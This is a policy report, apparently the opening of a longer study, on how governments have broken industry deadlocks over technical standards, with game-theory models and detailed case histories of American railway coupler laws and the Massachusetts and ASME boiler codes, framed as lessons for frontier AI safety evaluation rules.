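# When governments settle technical standards that industry could not agree on, and what this suggests for frontier AI safety rules

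## What a standards deadlock is and what a government can do about one

A technical standard is a written specification that products, tests or procedures should follow. For example, A4 paper from one company fits a printer from another because both companies follow the same published dimensions. Many standards start as voluntary documents, which committees of engineers draft on behalf of the firms that employ them. A standards deadlock occurs when firms or countries fail for years to agree on a standard that most of them say they want. Some governments have broken deadlocks by picking a standard, others have pushed industry to pick one, and a few have declined to act.

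The results of those choices are relevant to current AI policy. Some proposed rules would require developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) to run safety evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Others would require developers to report the computing used in training and any serious incidents. Each requirement needs a technical standard, and someone has to decide what that standard contains.

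A compatibility standard lets products from different makers work together. A standard screw thread, for example, lets one firm's nut fit another firm's bolt. A safety standard limits harm, often to people other than the firm that pays for compliance. Under a limit on car exhaust, for example, the carmaker pays for the cleaner engine and people on the street breathe cleaner air. According to *Four Paths to Compatibility*, a survey of the economics by Farrell and Simcoe (2011), compatibility standards make up about 43% of the catalogue of American National Standards. Much of the rest concerns safety and performance measurement.

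The installed base is the equipment already in use, which a new standard may make useless or costly to adapt. If a country changed the shape of its wall sockets, the installed base would include the sockets, lamps and kettles in every house. A mandate is a legal duty to follow a particular standard, such as a rule that every new car must have seat belts built to a set specification. Firms can legally ignore a voluntary standard, though they may lose customers.

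### Two problems that look alike

Suppose two firms make equipment that ought to work together. Firm 1 has designed its products around standard A, and firm 2 around standard B. In each cell below, the first number is firm 1's payoff and the second is firm 2's.

| | Firm 2 adopts A | Firm 2 adopts B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 adopts A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Firm 1 adopts B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both firms want a common standard, since either one gives them more than zero, but they disagree about which to adopt. Game theorists call this a battle of the sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither firm would want to change its choice once it saw the other's. The payoffs alone don't determine which equilibrium the firms will reach, or whether they will reach one.

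If the firms choose at the same moment without talking, the game has one equilibrium that treats them alike, in which each picks its own favourite 60% of the time. They then choose different standards 52% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 1.2, which is less than the 2 a firm gets by giving way to the other. If they tossed a coin and abided by the result, each would have an expected payoff of 2.5.

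A government can break this deadlock by announcing a standard, even if it can't punish anyone for ignoring it. If a minister announces standard A, firm 2 expects firm 1 to build A. Firm 2 then gets 2 from building A and 0 from building B, so it builds A even if it would have preferred B. The legal scholar Richard McAdams gives the example of a new society whose government announces that drivers will keep to the right. Most drivers will do so whether or not anyone enforces the rule, because nobody wants to meet oncoming traffic. McAdams (2008) argues in *Beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma* that technical standard-setting has the same structure, because it is in a firm's interest to conform once everyone else uses a standard.

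The announcement works by creating what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, an outcome that people choose because they expect others to choose it. McAdams and Nadler (2005), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, tested the idea in the laboratory with a harsher game, in which each player wants the other to back down and both do worst if neither does. A mere suggestion from a third party changed how people played, even when a mechanical device had picked it at random. The experiment shows that the mechanism exists, but it provides little evidence of how strong the mechanism is in an industry, where companies may have to rebuild factories to adopt a standard.

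The payoffs change if each firm has already built factories for its own standard. Suppose each firm then earns 2.2 by keeping its standard, even when the other does the same. Firm 2 would earn 2 by switching to standard A, so it will ignore the minister. But the two firms together would earn 5 with a common standard and only 4.4 without one. A government that wants the larger total has to compel the firm that switches, or compensate it. So a compatibility standard can also need a mandate when one firm would have to scrap a lot of equipment.

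The second problem concerns a costly safety test.

| | Firm 2 tests | Firm 2 skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Firm 1 skips the test | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If firm 2 tests, firm 1 gets 4 by skipping and 3 by testing. If firm 2 skips, firm 1 gets 2 by skipping and 1 by testing. Firm 1 gets one more unit by skipping in either case, and the same is true of firm 2, so both skip and get 2 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoners' dilemma. An announcement would not change this, because a firm that fully believes its rival will test still gains one unit by skipping.

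A penalty works if its expected size exceeds the one unit a firm gains by skipping the test. If inspectors catch every skipped test, a fine slightly above 1 is enough. If they catch one in five, the fine must exceed 5, which is more than a firm can earn in any cell of the table. Weak inspection therefore requires fines that a government may find hard to impose, and if the government cannot tell whether a firm has tested, no fine will deter skipping. Firms that deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes keep each other testing, with each testing as long as the other does, but this also requires each firm to see what the other did.

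Even this table makes safety standards look easier to establish than they often are. In the table, both firms prefer mutual testing to mutual skipping, so both would welcome a mandate that bound them equally. But when most of the harm from an untested product falls on third parties, the firms may well earn more if neither tests. Both would then rather avoid the cost of testing, so there is no deadlock between them, and the demand for a rule has to come from someone else.

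Abbott and Snidal (2000) make the same distinction among international standards in *International "Standards" and International Governance*. Some standards address harm that one party does to another, which is a prisoners' dilemma. Others address network effects, where each user of a technology gains from others using it too, which is a coordination problem. They argue that the different problems typically call for different mixtures of public and private governance.

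Few real cases fall wholly on one side of that line. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that almost any agreement between states first requires them to bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt, and that most then require monitoring and enforcement. He therefore objects to classifying each issue as a single type of game. A safety test fits his description well, because somebody must decide which test counts before anyone can punish a firm for skipping it, and each firm will favour the test that its own product passes easily. Fearon also finds that a deal is easier to enforce when the parties expect to live with it for longer, since a party that cheats now loses more later. But a long future also makes it worth holding out for better terms, which delays the deal.

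### Why deadlocks last

Markets do not always solve the first problem unaided. *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (Simcoe and Watson, 2016) points to many prominent cases in which incompatibility persisted, among them railway gauges, modems and instant messaging. Economists used to expect the market to "tip" to one standard, because a standard becomes more attractive to the next buyer as more people adopt it.

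The alternative is for the parties to negotiate before anyone makes an irrevocable choice. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) uses a simple model to compare this route, the committee, with the market, where nobody negotiates and coordination succeeds only if one party commits itself and the other follows. In the model, the committee is slower but reaches a common standard more often, and it does better overall even with the lost time counted against it. A hybrid, in which the parties negotiate but may also commit on their own, does better still.

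The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, reported in 1991 that its standards had taken an average of 87 months, more than seven years. By 1999 it reported that it had finished a fifth of its standards in under three years. Both figures come from *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe 2009), the working-paper version of an article that the *RAND Journal of Economics* published in 2012. The paper also gives a useful account of why committees stall.

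Standards committees decide by consensus, which the International Organization for Standardization takes to mean, roughly, that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue. Any determined participant can therefore delay a standard. Firms rarely pay each other to give in, partly because competition authorities might object and partly because payments would tempt firms to submit weak proposals to be bought off. Instead, disputes become wars of attrition, in which each side holds out until one concedes.

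In Farrell and Simcoe's model, two sponsors each propose a standard, and each knows only the quality of its own. Nobody earns anything until one sponsor concedes. The winner then receives W times the quality of the adopted standard and the loser receives L times that quality, with W larger than L. Their measure of vested interest is v = (W − L)/L. The payoffs of 3 and 2 in the first table give v = 0.5.

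At every moment a sponsor weighs the cost of waiting a little longer against the chance that its rival is about to give up. A sponsor with a good proposal gains more from winning and so holds out longer, which means that the better proposal wins. The price is time. A sponsor whose proposal has quality q concedes at

t(q) = (v/r) × ln(μ / K(q)),

where r is the rate at which the firms discount the future, μ is the average quality of proposals, and K(q) is the part of that average that comes from proposals better than q. The delay grows in proportion to v. If winning and losing paid the same, the firm with the worse proposal would concede at once.

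Delay can destroy much of a standard's value. Farrell and Simcoe's examples use a Pareto distribution of quality, in which most proposals are mediocre and a few are excellent. Suppose the average quality is 2 and the losing proposal is average. If the winner gets 1.5 times what the loser gets (v = 0.5), delay destroys about 29% of the standard's value before the loser concedes. If the winner gets three times what the loser gets (v = 2), delay destroys 75%.

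A neutral party can help even if it knows nothing about the technology. Farrell and Simcoe add a player who cannot judge the proposals and can only decide how long to wait before choosing one at random. One of their real-world examples is a government agency that must choose by a fixed date but will accept an industry recommendation that arrives in time. Waiting has some value because weak proposals drop out, but the neutral party should keep waiting only while the expected quality of the remaining proposals exceeds (1 + v) times the quality of the one whose sponsor is about to concede. Under many common distributions, this rule gives a single best time to step in, which comes earlier as vested interest grows. In the Pareto example with v at 2, the neutral party should choose at random on the first day instead of waiting for the committee to agree.

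In the model, a deadline set at the best time leads sponsors of weak proposals to concede before it arrives. When such a sponsor sees its rival still holding out near the deadline, it infers that the rival's proposal is probably much better. It would rather have its rival's good standard than have its own poor one chosen at random, so it concedes. A deadline set too late only slows concessions. One set too early brings many last-minute concessions, which tempt the authority to grant an extension, so firms have reason to doubt the deadline from the start.

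Three of the model's assumptions limit what a government can learn from it. The model assumes that both sponsors prefer either standard to none, which may not be true of a safety standard. Its welfare calculations include only the sponsors, not the users. It also assumes that a sponsor's patience depends only on the quality of its proposal, but in practice a large firm may outlast a small one that needs a standard soon, regardless of whose proposal is better. Some data support the model's central claim that vested interest lengthens delay. Farrell and Simcoe cite earlier work by Simcoe that found the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's main protocols, decided more slowly where vested interests were stronger.

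### What a government can do

Farrell and Simcoe's *Four Paths to Compatibility* describes four ways an industry can reach compatibility: a market contest between rival standards, negotiation in a committee, following a powerful leader, or converters that make rival systems work together imperfectly. A government can act as the leader by using a lever, something it controls that makes firms comply. Radio spectrum is a lever because nobody may broadcast without a licence. Money and access to the national market are others.

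The most direct thing a government can do is choose the standard itself. This is quick, and hardly anyone objects when the gains from agreement are large and the options differ little, as with the date on which clocks change. Farrell and Simcoe warn that in highly technical fields, officials may lack the expertise to choose well, a firm with a stake in the choice may capture them, and the whole industry may be locked into the standard the government backed.

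A government that doubts its own judgement can set a deadline and choose the standard itself only if industry has not agreed by then. Firms have to believe the threat. If they expect the agency to postpone the deadline or back down, the war of attrition will continue.

A government can also attach conditions to something firms want, such as a licence or a grant. The United States' 2009 stimulus law offered physicians incentives to adopt standardised electronic medical records, without favouring any specific technology. Such conditions affect only the firms that want what the government is offering.

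A fourth option is to write a private standard into law. Engineers from industry draft the standard, and a legislature or regulator makes it mandatory. This deals with the shortage of expertise and supplies the inspection and punishment listed as necessary in the second table. It also gives considerable influence to the firms that staffed the committee, and the law may become outdated when the committee revises its text.

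Finally, a government can stand aside, which is sometimes right. A contest in the market may reveal that a single standard was never necessary. Engineers first intended Bluetooth for home networking, but Wi-Fi took over that use, and Bluetooth found a lasting one in headsets and keyboards. Farrell and Simcoe cite Cabral and Kretschmer, who suggest that when settling on an inferior technology would be very costly, the best policy may be to prolong the contest so that everyone learns more. The drawbacks are that buyers wait for a winner and the losers write off their investment. The fight between rival standards for 56K modems seems to have held back consumers' purchases until the two sides accepted a compromise protocol.

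### How the eight cases were chosen

This report tests these options against eight episodes, from American railway couplers in the 1880s to the European Union's regulation of phone chargers in the 2020s. Each was chosen because industry had failed to agree on a standard, a government either acted or deliberately declined to, and the outcome is documented. The episodes include failures because successes alone could not show what made the difference.

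The criteria also skew the sample by excluding industries that agreed quietly among themselves, so the cases cannot show how often government help is necessary. All eight cases are American or European, and a deadlock that faded away leaves less of a record than one that ended in a statute or a lawsuit.

The same questions apply to each case:

- What did the firms disagree about, and which of the two payoff tables comes closer to their situation?
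- Who wrote the technical content of the standard, and what lever did the government hold?
- How large was the installed base when the government stepped in? The economic historian Paul David gave this matter of timing particular weight.
- Did firms comply, at what cost, and did the standard then hold up?
- How much of the result depended on firms wanting compatibility for their own sake?

Comparing the answers gives six conditions for a successful intervention. The last question matters most for frontier AI, because a developer that runs a safety evaluation or reports an incident takes on a burden mainly for other people's benefit.

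## American railway couplers, 1887–1904

In the 1880s American freight cars needed a new coupler, the device that joins one car to the next. For compatibility, it had to work with the couplers on other companies' cars, and for safety, it had to stop men from being crushed while joining cars. The industry's own engineers settled on a design in 1887, but in 1893 about five in six freight cars still had no automatic coupler.

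### The link and the pin

For most of the nineteenth century, freight cars used the link-and-pin coupler, whose history the U.S. Supreme Court summarized in *Norfolk & Western R. Co. v. Hiles* (1996), a ruling about a much later injury. A metal socket stuck out from the end of each car. As one car rolled towards another, a brakeman stood between them, guided an oblong iron link into the oncoming socket, and dropped a pin through a hole to hold it there. There was no standard design, so crews could spend hours finding links and pins that matched. The brakeman also had to keep clear of the "dead wood", the buffers that stopped the cars from running into each other. He could lose a finger, a hand or his life in a moment's inattention, as the Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads* explains.

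*Courting Risk* (Williams-Searle, 1999) describes how Edward Laughlin, a 21-year-old brakeman, was injured at Ackley, Iowa, one night in 1868. He stepped between the cars to couple them, and they came together too fast. Their bumpers missed each other, and the end of a brake rod went into his stomach. The railroad paid his wages for six months, and his medicine alone cost $400.

National figures began in 1889, when the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), a new federal agency that regulated railroads, compiled reports from the companies. Over the year, one in 117 trainmen (engineers, firemen, conductors and brakemen) died at work and one in 12 was injured. Williams-Searle thinks the true number of injuries was probably far higher, because the companies wrote the reports themselves. For the year to June 1891, the ICC counted 2,660 deaths and 26,140 injuries among all railroad employees. Coupling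 and uncoupling cars caused nearly 16% of the deaths and over 36% of the injuries, according to figures that President Benjamin Harrison presented to Congress and that the U.S. Supreme Court later quoted.

### Why a railroad gained little by going first

Accidents cost railroads very little. If a worker knew that a job was dangerous and did it anyway, courts usually held that he had assumed the risk and denied him damages. The economic historian Mark Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, estimates that a worker's death cost a railroad perhaps $200. So a railroad that bought safer couplers paid for a benefit that went mostly to its brakemen. Railroads saved money by not buying them, just as the firms with the costly safety test saved money by skipping it.

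But safer couplers also had a commercial use. Air brakes, which the engineer controls from the locomotive, did not work well on long freight trains because link-and-pin couplings left too much slack between cars. Tighter couplings made those brakes practical. Aldrich says that railroads saw the new equipment as a way to improve productivity as well as safety, and began to install it after 1888.

But a railroad acting alone could gain little of either benefit, because freight cars travelled over many companies' lines, while passenger cars rarely did. The Pennsylvania Railroad adopted an automatic coupler for its passenger cars in 1876 but left links and pins on its 13,697 freight cars, according to *The Strongest Handshake In The World* in the magazine Invention & Technology. Interchange was probably not the only reason, since re-equipping so many freight cars would have cost far more and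 a smooth ride mattered less for freight than for passengers.

A half-finished conversion to automatic couplers works badly. If a share *s* of cars have them and cars meet at random, *s*² of couplings join two automatic cars and 2*s*(1 − *s*) join an automatic car to an old one. When 10% of cars have the new coupler, only 1% of couplings are fully automatic and 18% are mixed. At 50%, a quarter are fully automatic and half are mixed. Real trains did not mix cars at random, but most of the benefit still comes late in the conversion.

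The mixed couplings were also dangerous. Makers cut a notch in the new couplers to take an old link, but it was hard to use. Trainmen told a Senate committee in 1892 that the introduction of different types had made their work more dangerous. Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer and former state railroad commissioner who led the campaign for a federal law, made the same complaint on behalf of the companies. He wrote in *Safety Appliances on the Railroads* (1903) that lines which had spent large sums on safety equipment still had to accept other lines' unequipped cars, so the work stayed dangerous for their men.

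### A standard that few railroads followed

The Master Car Builders' Association, a society of the managers who designed, bought and repaired railroad cars, put off choosing a standard coupler for years. It began serious tests in 1885 and in 1887 voted for the type that Eli Janney, a Virginia dry-goods clerk, had patented in 1873. Janney couplers hook together like the curled fingers of two hands. The brakeman sets the coupler open beforehand and stands clear. When the cars meet, the knuckle on one swings round the knuckle on the other, and a pin drops to lock them.

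By 1887 there were more than 4,000 coupler patents, and royalty disputes might have blocked a common standard. In 1888 the firm that made Janney's couplers prevented this by waiving part of his patent rights, which let any foundry make a compatible coupler. Adoption was still slow. The association could only recommend the standard, and according to Invention & Technology, "everybody was waiting for everyone else to act." Automatic couplers were on about 10% of freight cars in 1890 and about 16% in 1893, though some Senate witnesses put the share as high as 20% in 1892.

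The committee had reached its decision, but its members' employers did not carry it out. This failure differs from the war of attrition that Farrell and Simcoe modelled, in which sponsors of rival standards each wait for the other to concede.

### From state laws to a federal law

States required safety couplers before Congress did. Massachusetts required them on new and newly repaired cars in the mid-1880s, and Connecticut passed a coupler law in the same decade. In 1890 Iowa passed a law, drafted by Coffin, that also set a deadline of January 1895 for every car used in the state, and Nebraska copied it. These laws did little for brakemen directly, but they inconvenienced companies whose cars crossed state lines. According to the official history, *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald 1993), the states' requirements conflicted, and some in the industry joined state governments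 in asking for a single federal standard. *This Day in Labor History*, a Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post that draws on Aldrich's book *Safety First*, adds that the American Railway Association, a trade body, came to support a federal law in 1893 for this reason.

Coffin, by contrast, recalled railroad presidents and general managers coming to Washington by the dozen to oppose the bill. In his account, the southern lines were bitterly against it, while the Vanderbilt lines privately encouraged him. The president of the Pennsylvania Railroad told senators that his company would finish the job before the bill's deadline without a law. Coffin admitted that he wrote from memory, and he had reason to exaggerate his opponents' strength. But the House vote supports his account, since the bill passed by 181 to 85, narrowly clearing the required two-thirds. Most likely, state laws won over part of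 the industry, probably the lines that had already started to pay for couplers, and much of the rest resisted to the end.

The prospect of a law may also have sped up the industry's own work. Coffin overheard the chairman of a committee testing freight-train brakes explain why railroads were spending so much on the tests. The chairman said the public would soon force them to buy safety equipment, and they wanted to know what was safe to buy.

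### The Safety Appliance Act

President Harrison signed the U.S. Congress' *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, usually called the Safety Appliance Act, on 2 March 1893. From 1 January 1898, it banned any car from interstate traffic unless it had couplers "coupling automatically by impact" which men could release without going between the cars. Congress specified this result without naming Janney's design or any other, and left the engineering to the railroads.

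From the same date, every locomotive needed a power brake on its driving wheels and equipment to operate the brakes along the train. Each train also needed enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control its speed without men climbing on top of the cars to turn hand brakes.

Section 3 let railroads enforce the brake rule against each other. A company that had equipped enough of its own cars could lawfully refuse cars from connecting lines or shippers if their brakes did not work with its own. The section covers only brakes, though people often describe it as a general right to refuse non-compliant cars. The Act went further on couplers. It forbade a railroad to haul a non-compliant car on its line, or permit anyone to haul one there, even if the car belonged to someone else.

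The Act reversed the incentive that had held up the Janney coupler. Previously, a railroad that spent nothing on new couplers could still send its cars everywhere. Under the Act, it could not lawfully use those cars in interstate traffic, and a freight car that cannot leave its home line earns much less. Compliance was also easy to check, since a railroad worker could see what kind of coupler an arriving car had. This kind of rule depends on firms needing access to each other's networks, so it would do little in an industry where each firm could carry on alone.

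Congress gave the American Railway Association 90 days to choose a standard height for freight-car drawbars, the bars that carry the couplers. If it failed, the ICC had to choose one by July 1894. The association proposed a height in time, and the ICC adopted it on 6 June 1893. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Southern Railway Co. v. Crockett* (1914), the centre of the drawbar had to sit between 31½ and 34½ inches above the rails. The railway history site ORHF reports that the Master Car Builders had already set a height of 33 inches, with a three-inch allowance, in 1879. The companies agreed easily because a difference of an inch or two mattered little to any of them.

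The penalty was $100 for each violation. Railroad lobbyists had told Congress that the law would cost the industry $25 to $30 million, or about $25 to $30 for each of roughly a million freight cars. By that estimate, one fine was three or four times the cost of equipping a car. Coffin later put the total at no less than $100 million, which would make the two about equal, but a company could be fined repeatedly for the same car. The ICC had to report any violation it learned of to federal prosecutors. Under Section 8, a worker injured by an illegal car no longer assumed the risk, even if he had known about the car and stayed in his job. That gave injured men a reason to bring violations to court themselves.

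The Act also let the ICC extend the deadline for good cause, and the railroads petitioned for more time. The Pennsylvania, whose president had promised to comply early, asked for five more years, citing hard times and saying it had equipped only about half its cars. Coffin noted that the Chicago & Alton, the first company on the petition, had paid its usual 8% dividend every year from 1888 to 1898. Across the industry, 68% of cars had safety couplers by mid-1898. The ICC extended the deadline by two years and then by seven more months, to 1 August 1900.

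### Two automatic couplers that would not join

Four days after that last extension ran out, a brakeman named Johnson, working on a Southern Pacific freight train at Promontory, Utah, was ordered to couple the locomotive to a dining car. The locomotive had a Janney coupler, and the dining car had a Miller hook, an earlier automatic type common on passenger cars. Each coupled automatically with its own type but not with the other, so Johnson went between the locomotive and the car. The bumpers crushed his hand, and he lost it above the wrist.

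He sued and lost. In 1902 the federal appeals court ruled that the railroad had complied, since the locomotive and the dining car each had an automatic coupler and the Act did not require every coupler to join with every other. On that reading, a railroad could obey the law and still send men between the cars. The ICC immediately asked Congress to amend the Act, and Congress did so on 2 March 1903. The amendment applied the Act even when the two couplers were of different makes or types, and it expressly extended the coupler rule to locomotives. It also replaced the vague requirement for a sufficient number of braked cars with a minimum of half the cars in a train, which the ICC later raised to 75% and then 85%.

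In December 1904 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court in *Johnson v. Southern Pacific Co.* and gave Johnson a new trial. Chief Justice Fuller wrote that Congress had meant to keep men out from between the cars, and that couplers of different makes that would not join defeated that purpose. Railroads could use any design, but the designs had to work together. Fuller treated the 1903 amendment as restating what the Act had always meant.

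The industry eventually settled on one type anyway. According to ASME's *Janney Coupler*, Janney's model was the industry standard by 1916, and about 1.4 million freight cars carry such couplers today. Workers still had some reasons to step between cars. Hiles, the worker in the 1996 case, hurt his back straightening a drawbar that had swung off centre, as drawbars do in normal use. The Court held that the Act did not make the railroad automatically liable.

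### How much of the fall in deaths was the law's doing?

McDonald reprints a series on trainmen killed or injured while coupling and uncoupling cars. The table below shows these figures as rates per 1,000 trainmen.

| Year | Trainmen employed | Coupling deaths per 1,000 | Coupling injuries per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
| 1899 | 178,851 | 1.01 | 28.3 |
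| 1901 | 209,043 | 0.78 | 11.4 |
| 1904 | 253,834 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

Aldrich gives the same death rate, 1.73, for 1889, so there had been no improvement before the Act. By 1901 the death rate had fallen by 55% and the injury rate by 77%.

The Act cannot explain all of this. The largest one-year fall in deaths came between 1893 and 1894, when few railroads could have changed many couplers. A financial panic hit in 1893, and the railroads cut their train crews by 11%. Less traffic meant fewer couplings, and Aldrich finds for later decades that work became more dangerous in booms, when firms took on inexperienced men. More traffic and more inexperienced men may explain the rise in deaths in 1903 and 1904. Better counting may also explain it, because a 1901 law required railroads to send the ICC detailed accident reports every month. If so, the later figures understate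 the improvement.

A general improvement in railroad safety is a poor explanation for the fall in American coupling deaths, since the rest of the job became more dangerous. Aldrich's figures imply that trainmen's deaths from causes other than coupling and braking rose from 3.5 per 1,000 in 1889 to 4.5 in 1901. British trainmen's death rate from coupling fell by about a fifth over the same years, from 0.94 to 0.74, so some of the American fall might have happened without the Act, but probably not most of it.

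The large railroads would probably have converted eventually without the Act, because air brakes and tight couplings raised productivity. Before the Act, the share of cars with automatic couplers was growing by about two percentage points a year. Between 1893 and mid-1898 it grew by about ten points a year, despite a depression. This comparison somewhat overstates the Act's effect, because new technology often spreads slowly and then quickly, and each converted car made the next conversion more worthwhile.

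A voluntary conversion would have struggled to finish. If 68% of cars were converted and cars mixed at random, more than half of all couplings would still involve at least one old coupler. The injury rate follows this pattern fairly well. It fell unevenly through the 1890s, then by 60% between 1899 and 1901, as the last extension expired and railways had to convert their remaining cars or keep them out of interstate traffic.

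## Steam boilers in Massachusetts and the national boiler code, 1905–1919

Congress could regulate couplers because freight cars crossed state lines, but rules for factory boilers had to come from states, cities or the industry. In 1889, boiler makers agreed on a specification that no one had to follow. Massachusetts imposed rules after an explosion killed 58 people in 1905. Other states then wrote different rules, which gave the makers a reason to want a single national code.

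### Explosions, inspection and insurance

A steam boiler heats water under pressure in a closed metal vessel. If the vessel tears open, the pressure drops and much of the hot water turns to steam at once, with enough force to throw the boiler through a building. *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, an 1881 Scientific American article, reports that the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company counted 170 explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555. Woodworking mills had 47 of the explosions, more than any other kind of business.

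*Steam*, a boiler maker's book published in 1889, lists 198 boiler explosions in 1887 that killed or badly hurt 652 people, and notes that many others went unrecorded. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* puts the number of boilers in service in 1890 at about 100,000. On those figures, about one boiler in 500 exploded each year. Owners were also running boilers at higher pressures, about 80 pounds per square inch (psi) in 1890, up from 30 in 1850.

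The Hartford company opened in 1866. According to the insurer Munich Re, its current owner, it grew out of a discussion club that young businessmen had formed in 1857. Most factory owners then assumed that boilers would explode now and then and kill a worker or two. The company sold insurance together with regular inspection. It had to pay when an insured boiler exploded, so it had good reason to find the weak ones first. The actuarial paper *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* describes how the company's founders set premiums by weighing the cost of inspection and the probable losses.

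The company also wrote standards for building boilers, known as the Hartford Standards, which Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* dates to 1888. The American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted them a year later as its Uniform Steam Boiler Specifications.

The association could not make its members follow the specifications, and buyers did not have to ask for them or insure their boilers. A maker who used better plate and stronger joints had to charge more than a rival who did not, and an explosion in a customer's factory years later cost the maker little. The owner had more to lose than a railroad did in a coupling accident, since an explosion could destroy the factory. But the odds of an explosion were one in 500 a year, and many owners evidently took the risk.

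The states did little to change this. In 1869 Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* proposed compulsory inspection funded by licence fees and described existing state supervision as almost worthless. Some states later did more. In the 1880s the Minnesota Legislature provided for five inspectors to examine boilers in use, but inspecting existing boilers did not set rules for building new ones.

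### The Grover Shoe Factory

The R. B. Grover factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, employed about 400 people and had two boilers. On Sunday 19 March 1905 the staff shut down the larger one and lit the other, which had stood idle since an inspection in December. It exploded shortly before eight the next morning.

The blast brought down the part of the factory where about 200 people were working. Fire broke out within minutes, probably from the gas jets used in shoemaking, and reached many of those trapped in the wreckage. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), an article in the Hartford company's journal, The Locomotive, counted 58 dead and 117 injured, nearly nine in ten of the people in that part of the building. The largest piece of the boiler landed 211 feet away.

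The City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) blames an overworked boiler, but the evidence from 1905 points to a hidden crack. A safety plug designed to melt when the water runs low was still intact, so the boiler had enough water. The shell was a cylinder of steel plates three-eighths of an inch thick, with a lap seam, in which one plate edge overlaps the other and is riveted to it. Pressure pulls such a seam toward a true circle, so the plate bends a little beside the rivets every time the boiler heats up. Cracks can start there on the faces where the plates touch, and an inspector can't see them until one breaks through. Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of old machinery, lists X-rays and cutting a notch in the seam as the only reliable ways to find them.

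The Hartford company had inspected and insured this boiler since 1891, and its inspector had passed the boiler on 28 December 1904, so the company had a motive to call the crack undetectable. But at the inquest, two state inspectors agreed with three insurance company inspectors that it was undetectable. The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible, but said the moral responsibility lay with whoever had devised the lap-seam boiler.

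The insurer had covered the boiler even though its engineers knew that lap seams cracked. More frequent inspection would probably not have saved the factory, but a rule that banned the design or lowered its permitted pressure might have.

### The Massachusetts rules

Another boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Lynn, Massachusetts, in 1906, and the governor demanded prompt action in his inaugural address, according to ASME. The legislature passed a law on the operation and inspection of boilers in 1907. ASME incorrectly dates the law to 1909; the resulting Board of Boiler Rules had already published its rules in 1908. In the 1907 session, a Massachusetts House of Representatives bill, *An Act To Require Boiler Insurance Companies To Make A Detailed Return*, would have required insurers to report their inspections to the chief of the District Police.

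ASME's histories disagree about who created the Board. *The True Harnessing of Steam* says the society assembled it, while *140 Years and Counting* says Massachusetts established it and told its five members to write the state's boiler rules. The second version is almost certainly right, since the Board is still a state body. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Board of boiler rules*, the state fire marshal appoints a state inspector as chairman, an operating engineer, and one member each to represent the users, makers and insurers of boilers.

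The Board's first rules were short. They limited boiler pressure, with a maximum of 25 psi for cast-iron boilers, and covered details such as plugs and rivets. The state's power came from controlling which boilers could run in Massachusetts. A maker in another state could ignore the Hartford specifications and still find customers, but it could not sell a boiler to a Brockton factory that was not allowed to run it.

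### Twenty-two stamps on one boiler

Ohio wrote its own rules in 1911, then Michigan did, and other states and cities followed. A boiler built for one state might be illegal in the next, and complying with every set of rules was difficult and expensive for makers, according to *A Century as a Jurisdiction* by Cook, an engineer in California's boiler-safety office. Inspectors stamped each boiler to show which rules it met, and C. E. Gorton, who chaired a society that campaigned for uniform boiler laws, claimed to have seen one with 22 stamps.

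This changed what the makers wanted. Without rules, each firm could avoid the cost of safety, as in the table of two firms deciding whether to test. Once several states had rules, most makers had to pay for safety anyway, and they still disagreed only about which rules to follow. They would now benefit from a common standard, much as some railroads did when state coupler laws conflicted.

Edward Meier, who ran a boiler company and was president of ASME, proposed a national code in 1911. ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology* dates the committee to that September. John Stevens, a former member of the Massachusetts Board, chaired it, so the committee could draw on four years of experience with state rules. Brennan's list of members also includes an insurance engineer, two professors, a steel producer and two boiler makers. The list has nobody from the factories that used boilers or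 the unions whose members worked beside them.

The committee met plenty of opposition. Some engineers and company officials called the code too complicated or too close to regulation, some makers objected to limits on steam pressure, and several railroad managers wanted separate inspection rules for locomotives. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler trade, wrote to ASME in 1914 to protest "propaganda" for state control of boiler design. He accused the society of trying to sabotage his company.

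ASME nevertheless issued the first edition, dated 1914, in the spring of 1915. The work took about three and a half years, half the average that the International Electrotechnical Commission reported for its standards in 1991. One likely reason for the speed is that opponents could not avoid regulation by refusing to agree, because the states would keep writing rules without them.

### What the code fixed

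The first edition had 114 small pages. It covered the materials a boiler could be made from, the way makers joined the plates, the pressure the boiler could carry, and its inspection and testing. The pressure limit came from a calculation that an inspector could repeat:

P = (S × t × E) / (R × F)

Here S is the strength of the steel, t the thickness of the plate, E the strength of the seam as a fraction of that of solid plate, and R the radius of the shell. F is the factor of safety, the number of times stronger the boiler must be than its working pressure requires, and was 5 for new boilers.

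The Grover boiler had a radius of 36 inches and plates 0.375 inches thick. If its steel could bear 55,000 psi and the seam was 70% as strong as solid plate, the shell should have burst at about 401 psi, and a safety factor of 5 would have allowed it to run at 80 psi. This calculation assumes sound metal, so it overstates the strength of a boiler with a hidden crack. Regulators therefore required a larger safety factor for old lap-seam boilers, which lowered the pressure at which owners could run them.

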